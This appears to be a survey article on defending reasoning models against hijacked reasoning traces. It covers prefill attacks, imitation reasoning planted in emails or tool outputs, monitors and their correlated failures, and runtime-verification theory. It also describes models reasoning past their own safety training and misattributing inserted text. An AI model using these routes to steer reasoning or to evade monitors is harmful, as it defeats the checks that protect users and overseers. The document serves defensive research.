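# Mid-generation self-monitoring as a defense against hijacked reasoning traces

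## Reasoning traces, how they are hijacked, and what self-monitoring means

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. In the trace, the model typically restates the problem, tries an approach, checks it and sometimes abandons it. The final answer draws on this work. Reasoning traces improve performance on mathematics, coding and long tasks, but they also give attackers a target, because a trace that leads toward a harmful answer often ends in one. A hijacked trace is one that someone has inserted, edited or steered so that it leads toward an outcome the model would otherwise refuse or avoid.

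Mid-generation self-monitoring is a proposed defense in which a check that draws on the model itself examines the reasoning trace while the model is still generating it. If the check finds a problem, the system stops or redirects generation.

### How inserted text becomes the model's own past

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request $x$ and the tokens generated so far: $P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. A reasoning model generates its trace this way, between special markers, and then continues the same sequence in the same way to produce the final answer.

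The model keeps no separate record of which tokens it generated. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) describes such models as stateless: the next token depends only on the text supplied, and a chat application creates the appearance of memory by resending the whole conversation with every request. If someone supplies $k$ tokens as the start of the model's turn, the next token comes from $P(y_{k+1} \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_k)$, which is how *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) defines the operation. The formula has the same form as ordinary generation, so it does not distinguish text the model generated itself (on-policy) from text that another source placed in its turn (off-policy). Any clue to the difference has to come from the text, such as a style or opinion the model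 would rarely produce.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) measures how much the reasoning trace determines whether a model refuses a request. Four open models each wrote five traces for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, and the study sampled five answers from each trace. It then compared how much the answers varied across all the traces for a request with how much they varied once the trace was fixed. Fixing the trace removed much of the variation between refusing and complying in all four models, and almost all of it in GPT-OSS-20B. The trace is therefore a cause of the refusal or compliance, and whoever controls the trace has a good deal of control over the outcome.

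An older finding about models without reasoning traces explains why a bad start is so hard to undo. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, which they called shallow safety alignment. On harmful text, the predictions of safety-trained models differed sharply from those of versions without safety training at the first few tokens, and much less afterwards. The likely cause is that people seldom write training examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The idea does not carry over unchanged to reasoning models because, as Yamaguchi and her co-authors point out, the decision to refuse or comply can fall anywhere along the trace.

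### Three routes to a hijacked trace

Suppose a user asks an email assistant with access to a company's inbox and files to summarise a supplier's message and draft a reply. Partway through, the trace includes the thought that the assistant is allowed to forward a confidential price list to the supplier. The user never gave that permission, and without the thought the assistant would not attach the file.

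The most direct way to put the thought there is prefill, meaning text placed at the start of the model's own turn, which the model must then continue as if the text were its own. This requires control over the model's turn, which anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware has, as Struppek and colleagues note. With a hosted model, it depends on the provider's API. Brůna and colleagues found that DeepSeek's API exposes an editable field for reasoning, while two of OpenAI's endpoints ignore any model turn that the caller supplies. Prefill also has innocent uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* presented it as a way to fix an output format or keep a character consistent in role-play, but Claude 4.6 and later models reject requests that end in a prefilled turn, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. In the email case, only the assistant's operator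 or someone who had broken into the software between the user and the model could use prefill. Even with access, injecting reasoning without also prefilling the start of the answer had almost no effect in the tests by Brůna and colleagues.

An outsider can instead try to imitate the model's reasoning, for example by putting a passage in the supplier's message that reads like the assistant's deliberation about the price list. Such a passage arrives as ordinary data, through a document, a web page or a tool's output, so the attacker needs only a way to get text in front of the model and does not have to edit the model's turn. In the agent experiments in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knew which model was running but could not alter the model, its instructions or the surrounding software, or talk to the agent.

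Imitating a model's reasoning ought to fail as an attack, since the software labels each stretch of text with a role such as user, tool or reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigates why it often works. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal numerical vectors (its hidden states), to tell which role the model assigns to a token. The training text was identical across roles, so the probes could learn only from the labels. In a short conversation about gardening, tokens from the reasoning trace scored 85% on average for "this is reasoning" with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text, so style affected the scores more than the labels did. Illendula and colleagues found that wrapping imitated thoughts in reasoning markers made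 a large difference on some models and none on others. Labels and style probably both matter, in proportions that vary by model.

In the remaining route, the attacker only needs to send a prompt that leads the model to generate the bad reasoning itself. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, showed that a prompt can draw a model into long reasoning that weakens its refusal. Every token of such reasoning is on-policy, so the trace contains no foreign passage to find. Similar reasoning can also appear without an attacker. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that models trained on harmless reasoning tasks can argue their way past their own safety training. A check that looks for harm needs to catch those traces too.

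### Who gives the verdict

A self-monitor is a check on unfinished output made by the generating model itself. The model can give its verdict in words, most simply when the system pauses and asks it whether what it has written so far is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) describes a less direct method. At intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the system copies the generation in progress, inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn, and lets the copy run for up to 20 tokens. If a refusal appears, the system returns it and halts the original. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original continues. The inserted tokens return the model to the position where it was trained to refuse, without asking it about safety.

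The verdict can also come from the hidden states, without generating more text. In a second version of their method, Zhang and colleagues insert the same opening tokens, then use a linear probe to classify the hidden states at that point as harmful or not. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, read the hidden state at the end of each sentence of the trace and train a probe to predict whether the eventual answer will be safe. This counts as self-monitoring because the evidence is the generating model's own computation, though the term is slightly loose, since someone other than the model trains the probe and sets its threshold. A probe may pick up a signal that does not appear in the text, and in Chan and colleagues' comparison it predicted the outcome better than people or strong language models that read the text.

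The natural comparison for self-monitoring is a separate monitor, a different model or program that reads the output as it appears. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) run a second language model in parallel with the first to inspect each reasoning step and interrupt at the first unsafe one. They count a step as unsafe if its reasoning is faulty, such as when it misreads the task, draws an invalid inference or goes round in circles. They treat harmful content separately, since a logically sound trace can end in harmful advice and a harmless-looking answer can rest on corrupted reasoning.

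The choice between these monitors depends largely on independence. A self-monitor works from text that may have been hijacked, and that text appears as the model's own earlier reasoning. If the email assistant treats the permission to forward the price list as its own conclusion, it may base its verdict on that conclusion too. A separate monitor can receive the trace as material to inspect, but it needs extra computation and cannot access hidden states unless someone provides them.

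### Noticing harm, noticing authorship, stopping, recovering

People often speak of a model "catching" a hijacked trace, which can mean any of four things.

Noticing harm in an unfinished trace means predicting where the trace will lead. *Self-ReSET* (2026) calls a trajectory unsafe once it puts the model in a state from which an unsafe completion is highly likely, even if nothing harmful has been written yet. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) measures this directly by sampling continuations from prefixes (the part of a trace generated so far), labelling each continuation safe or unsafe, and having monitors predict the label from the prefix. How alarming the text looks does not reliably predict the outcome. Chan and colleagues describe a model that recognised in its trace that a request was illegal, concluded that it should not respond, and then answered anyway. Likewise, the email assistant's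 trace could mention the confidential price list a dozen times and still lead to a proper reply. In the email example, noticing harm means judging that the assistant will probably attach the file once the thought has been inserted.

Noticing foreign authorship means recognising that the thought about forwarding came from somewhere else. A refusal does not demonstrate this, because the model may only be reacting to harmful content. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using low-stakes questions, such as a choice between two kinds of video game. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings, then inserted text arguing for the other answer. They measured detection (whether the model, when asked, disowned the inserted text) and resistance (whether it went back to its usual answer). Models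 often showed one without the other. When the researchers tampered with the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.5, the model returned to its usual answer but claimed the inserted text as its own in 25% of trials.

An authorship check would flag harmless text that the model didn't write, such as an output format prefilled by a developer, and would miss harmful text that the model wrote itself.

Stopping means that generation ends or the action does not happen. The email assistant has to be stopped before it sends the message, because a check that runs afterwards can only record what happened. A model may notice an insertion and still not stop. When Wang and colleagues wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4.5's answer, rather than inserting text into its reasoning, the model disowned the insertion but still followed it in 28% of trials. Outside software can also stop a model that has not noticed anything.

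Recovery requires more, because the user still wants a summary and a reply. The assistant has to disregard the false permission, finish the task and leave the price list where it is. It can do this by correcting itself later in the same trace. Alternatively, the system can perform a rollback, which means discarding output back to a checkpoint (a saved earlier state) and generating again from there. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) test self-correction in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They start the model on a flawed piece of reasoning, let it generate the rest of the trace and the answer, and judge only the answer.

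An assistant that recovers from an injection may still not tell its user about it. Illendula and colleagues recorded separately whether the agent's final response mentioned the injected text, because someone who reads only a clean summary would not learn that the supplier's message contained a planted thought.

### Four measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful output. Counting rules vary enough to affect the rate substantially. Struppek and colleagues prepared 23 prefill strategies with five variants of each, and in their broadest figure a request counts as broken if any variant of any strategy works. That figure reflects an attacker who keeps trying, so it will be far higher than the success rate for single attempts.

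Peng and colleagues define the safety score as the percentage of completions that a judge, in their case another language model, rates safe, so a higher score means fewer successful attacks. For the same attempts and the same yes-or-no judge, a safety score of 80% is equivalent to an attack success rate of 20%. Judges differ across papers, so one paper's safety score can be only roughly converted for comparison with another's attack success rate.

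A false alarm occurs when a check flags harmless output, and over-refusal occurs when an assistant refuses a harmless request. If the user really had told the assistant to send the price list, a monitor that flagged the trace would be raising a false alarm, and an assistant that then declined to send the file would be over-refusing. A false alarm doesn't have to end in a refusal, since the system might look again and carry on, and a model with no monitor can over-refuse through its training alone. Both rates belong next to any safety score, because an assistant that refuses every request scores 100%. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues also ran their checks on ordinary mathematics, coding and general-knowledge questions, where any refusal is a mistake.

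## Theory: what a monitor can decide from unfinished reasoning

Runtime verification is the study of how to check a program while it is still running, and judging an unfinished reasoning trace is a new case of this older problem. As Bollig explains in *Runtime Verification* (2026), a monitor needs only the events that the system produces, so it can work without a model of the system's inner workings. The field also has exact definitions of what a monitor can and cannot conclude. Some of these definitions apply unchanged to reasoning text, but others depend on conditions that a hijacked trace breaks.

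### Verdicts on an unfinished run

Treat each thing the email assistant does, such as opening a file or sending a message, as an event. A run is an infinite sequence of events, since the theory grew up around systems that may never stop. A property is the set $L$ of all runs that keep some rule. At any moment the monitor has only a finite prefix $u$ of the run. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, calls $u$ a good prefix if every possible continuation $w$ keeps the rule, and a bad prefix if every possible continuation breaks it:

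$$u \text{ is good if } uw \in L \text{ for all } w; \qquad u \text{ is bad if } uw \notin L \text{ for all } w.$$

The monitor outputs "true" on a good prefix, "false" on a bad prefix, and "not yet known" on anything else. A "true" or "false" verdict is permanent because it holds for every way the run could continue.

A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix. "The assistant never sends the price list" is an example, since the violation is complete as soon as the message is sent. A property is a co-safety property if every run that satisfies it has a good prefix, as with "the assistant eventually drafts a reply".

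For the price-list rule, the monitor can output "false" but never "true", because the assistant could still send the file later. An hour without a "false" verdict therefore doesn't guarantee that the assistant will follow the rule for the next minute. In *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed a finer classification that separates rules for which a monitor can detect only violations from rules for which it can detect only satisfaction, partly because programmers were writing code to handle verdicts that could never occur.

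### Monitorability

A property is monitorable if, after any finite prefix $u$, there is some finite continuation $v$ that makes $uv$ good or bad. Bauer credits Pnueli and Zaks with the first formal version of this idea. (Research on reasoning models also uses the word "monitorability", more loosely, for how reliably an overseer can spot misbehaviour from a trace.)

Every safety property is monitorable, by a proof that follows Bollig's. Let $u$ be any prefix. If every continuation of $u$ satisfies the property, $u$ is good and the verdict is already "true". Otherwise some run $uw$ violates the property and, because it is a safety property, that run has a bad prefix $x$. If $x$ is longer than $u$, then $x = uv$ for some finite $v$, which is the continuation we need. Otherwise $u$ starts with $x$, so $u$ is bad too.

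The rule "every request is eventually answered" is not monitorable. Whatever has happened so far, the system could still keep the rule by answering everything outstanding and receiving no more requests, or break it by receiving one more request and never answering it. No finite prefix is good or bad, so the monitor always outputs "not yet known". Bauer uses a version of this example, as does *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (Pinisetty, Antignac and colleagues, 2018).

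Published definitions of monitorability differ in which rules they count as monitorable. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) found no generally accepted definition, and found errors in some of the frequently cited ones. Their test case is the rule "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached". Under Pnueli and Zaks's definition it is monitorable, because a failure could always still happen and show that the rule is broken. Stricter definitions, which require the monitor to catch every violation, exclude it, because a run can also break the rule by never reaching success, and no finite prefix shows that. "Never send the price list, and eventually reply to the supplier" has the same form. Aceto and colleagues suggest treating monitorability as a spectrum, in which more rules are monitorable when less is required of the monitor. They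 always require soundness, meaning that a verdict must not contradict the rule.

Reasoning traces end, at the latest when the software cuts them off at a token limit. Every rule is therefore monitorable in a trivial sense, since the monitor can wait until the trace ends to decide whether the rule was broken. But delay matters as much as certainty for a monitor that is supposed to interrupt, because a verdict at the last token comes too late if the assistant sent the email halfway through. Bollig gives an example of a system in which the observer is certain to learn of a hidden fault eventually but may have to wait arbitrarily long.

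### A broken rule and a bad forecast

The rule that no forbidden instruction appears in a trace is a safety property. Once such an instruction appears, the trace so far is a bad prefix, meaning that nothing the model writes afterwards can undo the violation. If "forbidden instruction" means an exact string, ordinary code can check the rule without error.

Most useful rules concern meaning, though, so some component has to decide whether a sentence falls under a rule. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, call this component the labelling function. It turns text into simple facts ("the assistant has claimed permission"), and a logical monitor then checks the rules against those facts. They prove that such a monitor is sound if the labelling function never assigns a wrong fact or misses a relevant one. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the same two layers for conversations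 that build up to a harmful request over several turns. The split also has a practical motive. In the experiments by Alamdari and colleagues, language models asked to judge whole logs got worse as the relevant events moved further apart and the number of rules grew, while even small models did well when they only had to label events.

No labelling function for natural language is perfect, and a monitor with permanent verdicts cannot withdraw a false alarm. Suppose a labeller wrongly marks one harmless sentence in a thousand as a forbidden instruction, and that these errors are independent. Over a trace of 300 sentences, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.999^{300}$, or about 26%. Alamdari and colleagues deal with this by adding a version that resets after each violation and continues monitoring. Its verdicts are not permanent, but it gives a usable count of violations.

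"This reasoning will end in harm" is a different kind of statement. It concerns a future that the prefix leaves open. A language model gives at least some probability to every token (though sampling settings may exclude the least likely ones), so from almost any prefix there is a path to a refusal and another path to a harmful answer. The classical verdict would stay at "not yet known" until the harm was on the page. The useful quantity is a probability:

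$$r_t = P(\text{unsafe completion} \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_t),$$

where $x$ is the request and $y_1, \ldots, y_t$ are the tokens so far. This number is well defined because text generation is a Markov chain, a process in which the current state fixes the odds of the next one. Here the state is the whole text so far. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) models generation this way in order to check probabilistic rules. Runtime verification has its own name for the task, predictive monitoring, and *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) proposes using language models to supply the plausible continuations that it needs.

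The email assistant example shows how the two kinds of statement differ. The risk figures below are invented. The rule is that the trace never contains a claim of permission to forward the price list.

| Step | Newest sentence in the trace | Risk $r_t$ of sending the list | Verdict on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the user's task | 0.02 | Not yet known |
| 2 | Claims permission to forward the list (inserted) | 0.70 | False |
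| 3 | Asks who gave that permission | 0.25 | False |
| 4 | Decides to reply without the attachment | 0.02 | False |

The risk rises and then returns to its starting level because the model recovered, but the verdict on the rule does not change back. The last column is the one to check for tampering with the trace, and the risk is the one to use when deciding whether to block the email.

While the model is writing, the risk at each step equals the average of its possible next values, weighted by how likely the model is to produce each one. At step 2, for example, the model questions the permission with probability 0.4, which lowers the risk to 0.25, and otherwise commits to attaching the file, which raises it to 1. The risk at step 2 is therefore $0.4 \times 0.25 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.70$, and this value already includes the chance of recovery. Because of this averaging property, Ville's inequality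 limits how often a low risk turns into a high one. If the model writes every token itself, the chance that the risk ever climbs from 0.02 to 0.70 or more is at most $0.02/0.70$, about 3%. This limit doesn't apply to inserted text, so a sudden jump is suspicious, though it doesn't prove that text was inserted.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, cut the traces of four open models at various points and sampled eight answers from each cut. They scored each set of answers from 0 (unanimous) to 1 (evenly split between refusing and complying). A fifth of the way through the trace, the average score was already below 0.2. They also looked for swings, where the text went from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse. Between 15% and 34% of traces had at least one swing, depending on the model, but 71–92% of swings had no statistically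 significant effect on the outcome. The rest nearly always pushed the outcome the way the text suggested. A sentence like the one at step 3 can therefore signal a real change in the outcome, but a monitor that lowers its estimate whenever it reads one will usually be wrong to do so.

These were ordinary requests with no inserted reasoning, so the figures may not apply to hijacked traces. *SafeChain* (2025) graded reasoning and answers separately and found that recovery was more common. About 39% of responses with unsafe reasoning in one comparison, and 18% in another, still ended in a safe answer.

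Ri and colleagues, like Chan and colleagues, sample the answer the model gives if its reasoning stops at the cut, whereas the forecast $r_t$ lets the reasoning continue. After step 2, an assistant that had to act at once would have no chance to question the permission, so the measured risk would probably be higher than 0.70. A system that will let the model continue needs $r_t$, which takes more computation to estimate.

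### Why the text cannot show who wrote it

A monitor faces harder limits when judging whether someone has already tampered with a trace than when forecasting the risk in how the trace will continue.

A trace $s$ that contains the claim of permission could have arisen in two ways. Either the model generated every token, or someone inserted the claim. A detector that works from the text computes some function $D(x, s)$ of the request and the trace, and both are identical in the two cases. It therefore returns the same answer each time and is wrong in one case. Adding randomness doesn't help, since the odds of each answer would also be the same. The argument assumes only that the model had some chance of writing $s$ itself. Bollig describes a minimal version of this situation, in which a system's faulty and healthy runs produce identical observations, so no observer can diagnose it.

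The argument also applies to hidden states, even though they are richer than the text, because the model computes them from the text. The same tokens fed to the same model produce the same hidden states, apart from small numerical differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about services that check whether a provider ran the model it advertised. Matching hidden states show that the text and the states are consistent with each other, but not that the model sampled the text. A probe on hidden states may still find signs of foreign text that are hard to see in the words, but it cannot distinguish between two histories that produced the same text.

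What remains is a bet about which history is more likely. Let $m(s)$ be the probability that the model would write a passage $s$ at this point, and $h(s)$ the probability that an attacker would insert it. The best possible test compares the two. Suppose one passage in a hundred is inserted, the model would write this particular one with probability one in a million, and an attacker would insert it with probability one in a thousand. The chance that it is an insertion is then

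$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.001}{0.01 \times 0.001 + 0.99 \times 0.000001} \approx 0.91.$$

A self-monitor has an advantage here because the generating model can compute $m(s)$ exactly. It has no access to $h(s)$, so in practice it has to measure how surprising the passage is by the model's usual standards. But an unusual request or an odd document can make the model's own writing surprising too.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, set out how well any such test can do. They were comparing human and machine text, but the mathematics applies to any two sources. It depends on the total variation distance, $TV(m, h)$, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. It runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never overlap. For every detector,

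$$\text{false alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} \geq 1 - TV(m, h).$$

At a distance of 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 90%, compared with 100% for a detector that flags at random.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this bound. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) argued that detection will get harder because the distance between human and machine writing shrinks as models improve. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a detector can collect more samples, and that its errors shrink exponentially with the number of samples unless the two sources are identical. Their motivating case was a social media account with many posts. A hijacked trace is closer to the pessimistic case, because the inserted passage may be one sentence long and the monitor cannot get more text from the attacker.

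If the inserted text is a sample from the same model in the same context, then $m$ and $h$ are identical and the distance is 0. In the example above, the text would then provide no evidence either way, and the chance of an insertion would stay at its initial 1% however much text the monitor read.

An attacker would presumably want to insert harmful passages in particular. Suppose the inserted text always comes from a set of passages that lead towards harm, but otherwise follows the model's own distribution, and that the model produces a passage from this set 2% of the time without interference. The attacker is then 50 times as likely as the model to produce any given passage in the set, so the exact wording gives no further evidence of who wrote it. The authorship test therefore reduces to a test for harmful reasoning, which a monitor might as well run directly.

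A monitor can be certain who wrote a piece of text only if it has information beyond the text itself. The simplest source is a record, kept by the serving software, of which tokens the model generated. Karvonen and colleagues show that a recorded random seed can serve much the same purpose. The seed fixes the random numbers used in sampling, so a second party can rerun the model and see which tokens it should have produced. In their tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and numerical noise between machines explained most of the mismatches. A watermark deliberately makes the model's text differ from inserted text by biasing its choice of words in a pattern that a detector can look for. This makes a statistical test possible again, but the test doesn't prove who wrote the text. How well models recognise inserted text without any of these aids has to be tested by experiment.

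### A monitor that shares the failure

A classical monitor is separate from the system it observes. In the set-up that Pinisetty and colleagues describe, the monitor reads events from a black box and does not influence the execution. A self-monitor runs on the same weights as the generator and reads the same context, including anything an attacker has put there. If the model writes its verdict into the trace, it then continues from text that includes the verdict, so monitoring changes the run. Checking a separate copy of the trace, as Zhang and colleagues do, avoids that last problem, but the monitor still shares the generator's weights and context.

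The cost of sharing depends on how often the generator and the monitor fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same claims, and it holds for any pair of yes-or-no errors. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the generator follows the false permission, $p_2$ the chance that the monitor misses it, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two failures. Write $s_i$ for the standard deviation of each failure, which is $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. Then

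$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2.$$

Their worked case has error rates of 10% for the generator and 5% for the monitor. If the errors are independent, both fail 0.5% of the time. If the monitor fails only when the generator has also failed, both fail 5% of the time, ten times as often, although neither is less accurate on its own. At a correlation of 0.28, the average they measured between probes on different models, both fail about 2.3% of the time. For the email assistant, the important figure is the monitor's miss rate when the generator has already gone wrong, which is 5% under independence, 23% at a correlation of 0.28, and 50% in the worst case. Testing the monitor on its own would give a miss rate of 5% in all three cases.

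A self-monitor's errors are likely to correlate strongly with the generator's, because both read the same planted sentence with the same training. Models can also miss their own mistakes without an attacker. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), Theron tested four open models and found that their stated confidence barely distinguished faulty steps in mathematics from sound ones.

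Reading hidden states instead of words does not make errors independent. Across 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that two probes both accepted a false claim 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for two models answering in words. The probes did better only because they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

Using a different model as the monitor makes it only partly independent. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation for one type of probe fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*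 (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter without access to the model's internals can catch every harmful case. They take this as a reason to build judgement into the model itself. However, the correlation figures above come from models judging fixed claims in isolation, so they do not capture the benefit of reading a hijacked trace as someone else's text.

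### Which guarantees survive tampering

Exact rules about tokens still work on a hijacked reasoning trace, as long as ordinary code does the checking. An inserted passage can't mislead a string comparison the way it can mislead a model, and the rules apply no matter who wrote the text. They are narrow, however, because a rule against certain strings doesn't cover paraphrases.

The same logic applies to rules about meaning, but the monitor's verdicts are no longer certain. The theorem of Alamdari and colleagues is still valid, but it requires a perfect labelling function, which the monitor doesn't have here. If the hijacked model does the labelling, the estimate of false alarms over 300 sentences can't be used to predict misses either, because it assumes random errors and an attacker can choose text that causes the labeller to err.

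A probe's error rate is measured on a particular set of traces and holds for traces like those. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on hidden states to find errors that two models shared. It ranked a shared error above a correct judgement 82% of the time on familiar datasets but only 64–66% of the time on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker has a strong incentive to produce traces unlike the training data.

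Forecasting by sampling is the exception, because shared weights and context are an advantage here. Alamdari and colleagues estimate such a risk by sampling continuations of the unfinished run and counting the violations. Copies of the same model reading the same tampered context sample from exactly the distribution that the formula requires, whereas a different model would complete the trace differently. If the inserted thought makes the assistant likely to send the file, the copies will be likely to send it too. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 185 completions are enough to put the estimate within 0.1 of the true risk with 95% confidence. Small risks are easier to miss entirely. If the true risk is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 completions contain no unsafe one.

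That is a lot of computation for a single check, and the designer must still decide how often to check and what to do after an alarm. The method also needs a grader for the completions. If the hijacked model grades them in the same context, the shared failure returns, so the grader should see the completed action without the reasoning that led to it. An agent's future actions also depend on inputs it has not yet received. The sampling method of Alamdari and colleagues can look several steps ahead by assuming that no new input arrives after the next one, but a real email assistant may open another message containing another planted thought before it finishes the task.

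## Theory: how often to check and where to return after an alarm

A system that rarely checks a trace will detect a hijack late, and one that checks constantly uses more computation and raises more false alarms. Simple arithmetic can resolve much of this trade-off. Older research covers what to do after an alarm, both in computer security and in supercomputing, where programs often have to recover from errors partway through a long run.

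### How long a hijack goes undetected

Suppose the system checks the trace every $k$ tokens, and each check after the harm begins detects it with probability $d$. The harm can begin anywhere between two checks, so on average the next check comes $k/2$ tokens later. Each miss adds another $k$ tokens, and the average number of misses before a detection is $(1-d)/d$. The mean delay is therefore about

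$$\frac{k}{2} + k\,\frac{1-d}{d} = k\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

Checking every 100 tokens with a 90% chance of detection gives a mean delay of about 61 tokens. A much weaker check can match this if it runs more often. Checking every 50 tokens with a 60% chance of detection gives a mean delay of 58 tokens.

The formula assumes independence, meaning that a miss at one check doesn't change the odds at the next. That is unlikely when the same model checks nearly the same text each time. In the extreme case, a monitor detects 90% of hijacks at the first check and never detects the other 10%, however often it checks. Under independence, only 0.1% of hijacks would get past three checks.

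An average delay can also hide cases where detection comes too late. Suppose the email assistant sends the price list 150 tokens after the inserted claim of permission. With checks 100 tokens apart, one or two checks are equally likely to fall within that stretch. Even if the checks miss independently, they all miss in $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.01$, or 5.5%, of cases. One extra check immediately before the email goes out cuts this to 0.55%. Halving the interval instead would cut it to 0.1%, but would double the number of checks over the whole trace.

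### How false alarms add up

False alarms accumulate over checks. If each check on a harmless trace has a false-alarm rate of $a$ and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is $1-(1-a)^n$. A trace of 10,000 tokens with a check every 100 tokens has 100 checks, so its chance of a false alarm is 9.5% if $a$ is 0.1%, and 63% if $a$ is 1%. To keep that chance at 1%, $a$ would have to be about 0.01%.

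An obvious way to reduce false alarms is to act only after two alarms in a row. How well this works depends almost entirely on whether errors at successive checks are independent. The table compares independent errors with clustered ones, where half of all false alarms are followed by another at the next check. In both columns, a single check is wrong 1% of the time.

| Rule | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
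|---|---|---|
| Act on one alarm | 63% of harmless traces | 40% |
| Act on two alarms in a row | 1% | 22% |

Clustering makes the simple rule look better, because the same number of errors falls on fewer traces, but it removes most of the stricter rule's benefit. Clustering is also the more realistic assumption. If a legitimate discussion of confidential prices triggers one check, the next check will cover the same discussion.

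The stricter rule also takes longer to trigger. With independent checks, two detections in a row take $(1+d)/d^2$ checks on average, which raises the mean delay in the earlier example from 61 tokens to 185. By then, the email assistant would usually have sent the file. Running the second check immediately would avoid the wait, but it adds evidence only if it is a different kind of check.

### What a check costs

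Zhang and colleagues use 20-token trial continuations. Running one every 100 tokens increases the number of tokens the model generates by up to 20%, while a probe that needs one extra token at the same interval adds about 1%. The increase in waiting time may differ from these percentages because it depends on how the software schedules the work.

The checks take this little compute because of the KV cache. For every token, a model computes vectors called keys and values, which it uses to generate later tokens. The serving software stores them so that the model has to process each token only once. A token's keys and values depend only on the text up to that point, so a trial continuation can share the stored entries and append its own. The software then deletes the additions and the original trace resumes. Without the cache, 100 checks on a 10,000-token trace would have to process prefixes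 of 100, 200 and so on up to 10,000 tokens, for a total of 505,000 tokens, about fifty times the length of the trace. With the cache, the checks generate at most 2,000 tokens.

Going back also takes little computation because of the cache. To return to token 4,000, the software deletes every later entry, so each position in the trace is already a checkpoint.

### Halting, holding back and replacing

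The simplest response to an alarm is to stop. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when the next step would break a rule. In one of the paper's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule, a security automaton, has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it into the second state, which has no transition for sending, so an attempt to send ends the run.

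Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. Halting can stop the price list from leaving the company, but it can't produce the reply that the user asked for. The example rule would prevent the assistant from replying at all once it had opened a file. A rule that is stricter than necessary, which is the formal equivalent of over-refusal, still prevents every violation, and Schneider notes that the limiting case is a rule that permits nothing.

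Schneider's result also requires isolation, meaning that the program must not be able to alter the monitor's state or rules. Ordinary code that counts file reads and blocks the send function meets this condition. A self-monitor that answers in words does not, because it shares its context with the generator.

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can change a program's actions as well as stop them. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which can suppress or insert actions. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions until the whole series is acceptable, then release them together, much as a database commits a transaction. This lets it enforce some rules that halting can't, such as the rule that any run that does something must eventually perform an audit. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018)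 describes shields, which replace one action with another. For the email assistant, a shield might send the same reply without the attachment.

Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule. It is transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule, so a false alarm that rewrites a harmless reply violates transparency. They also note that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the response, and then decide that the email should not have been sent. This limit applies directly here.

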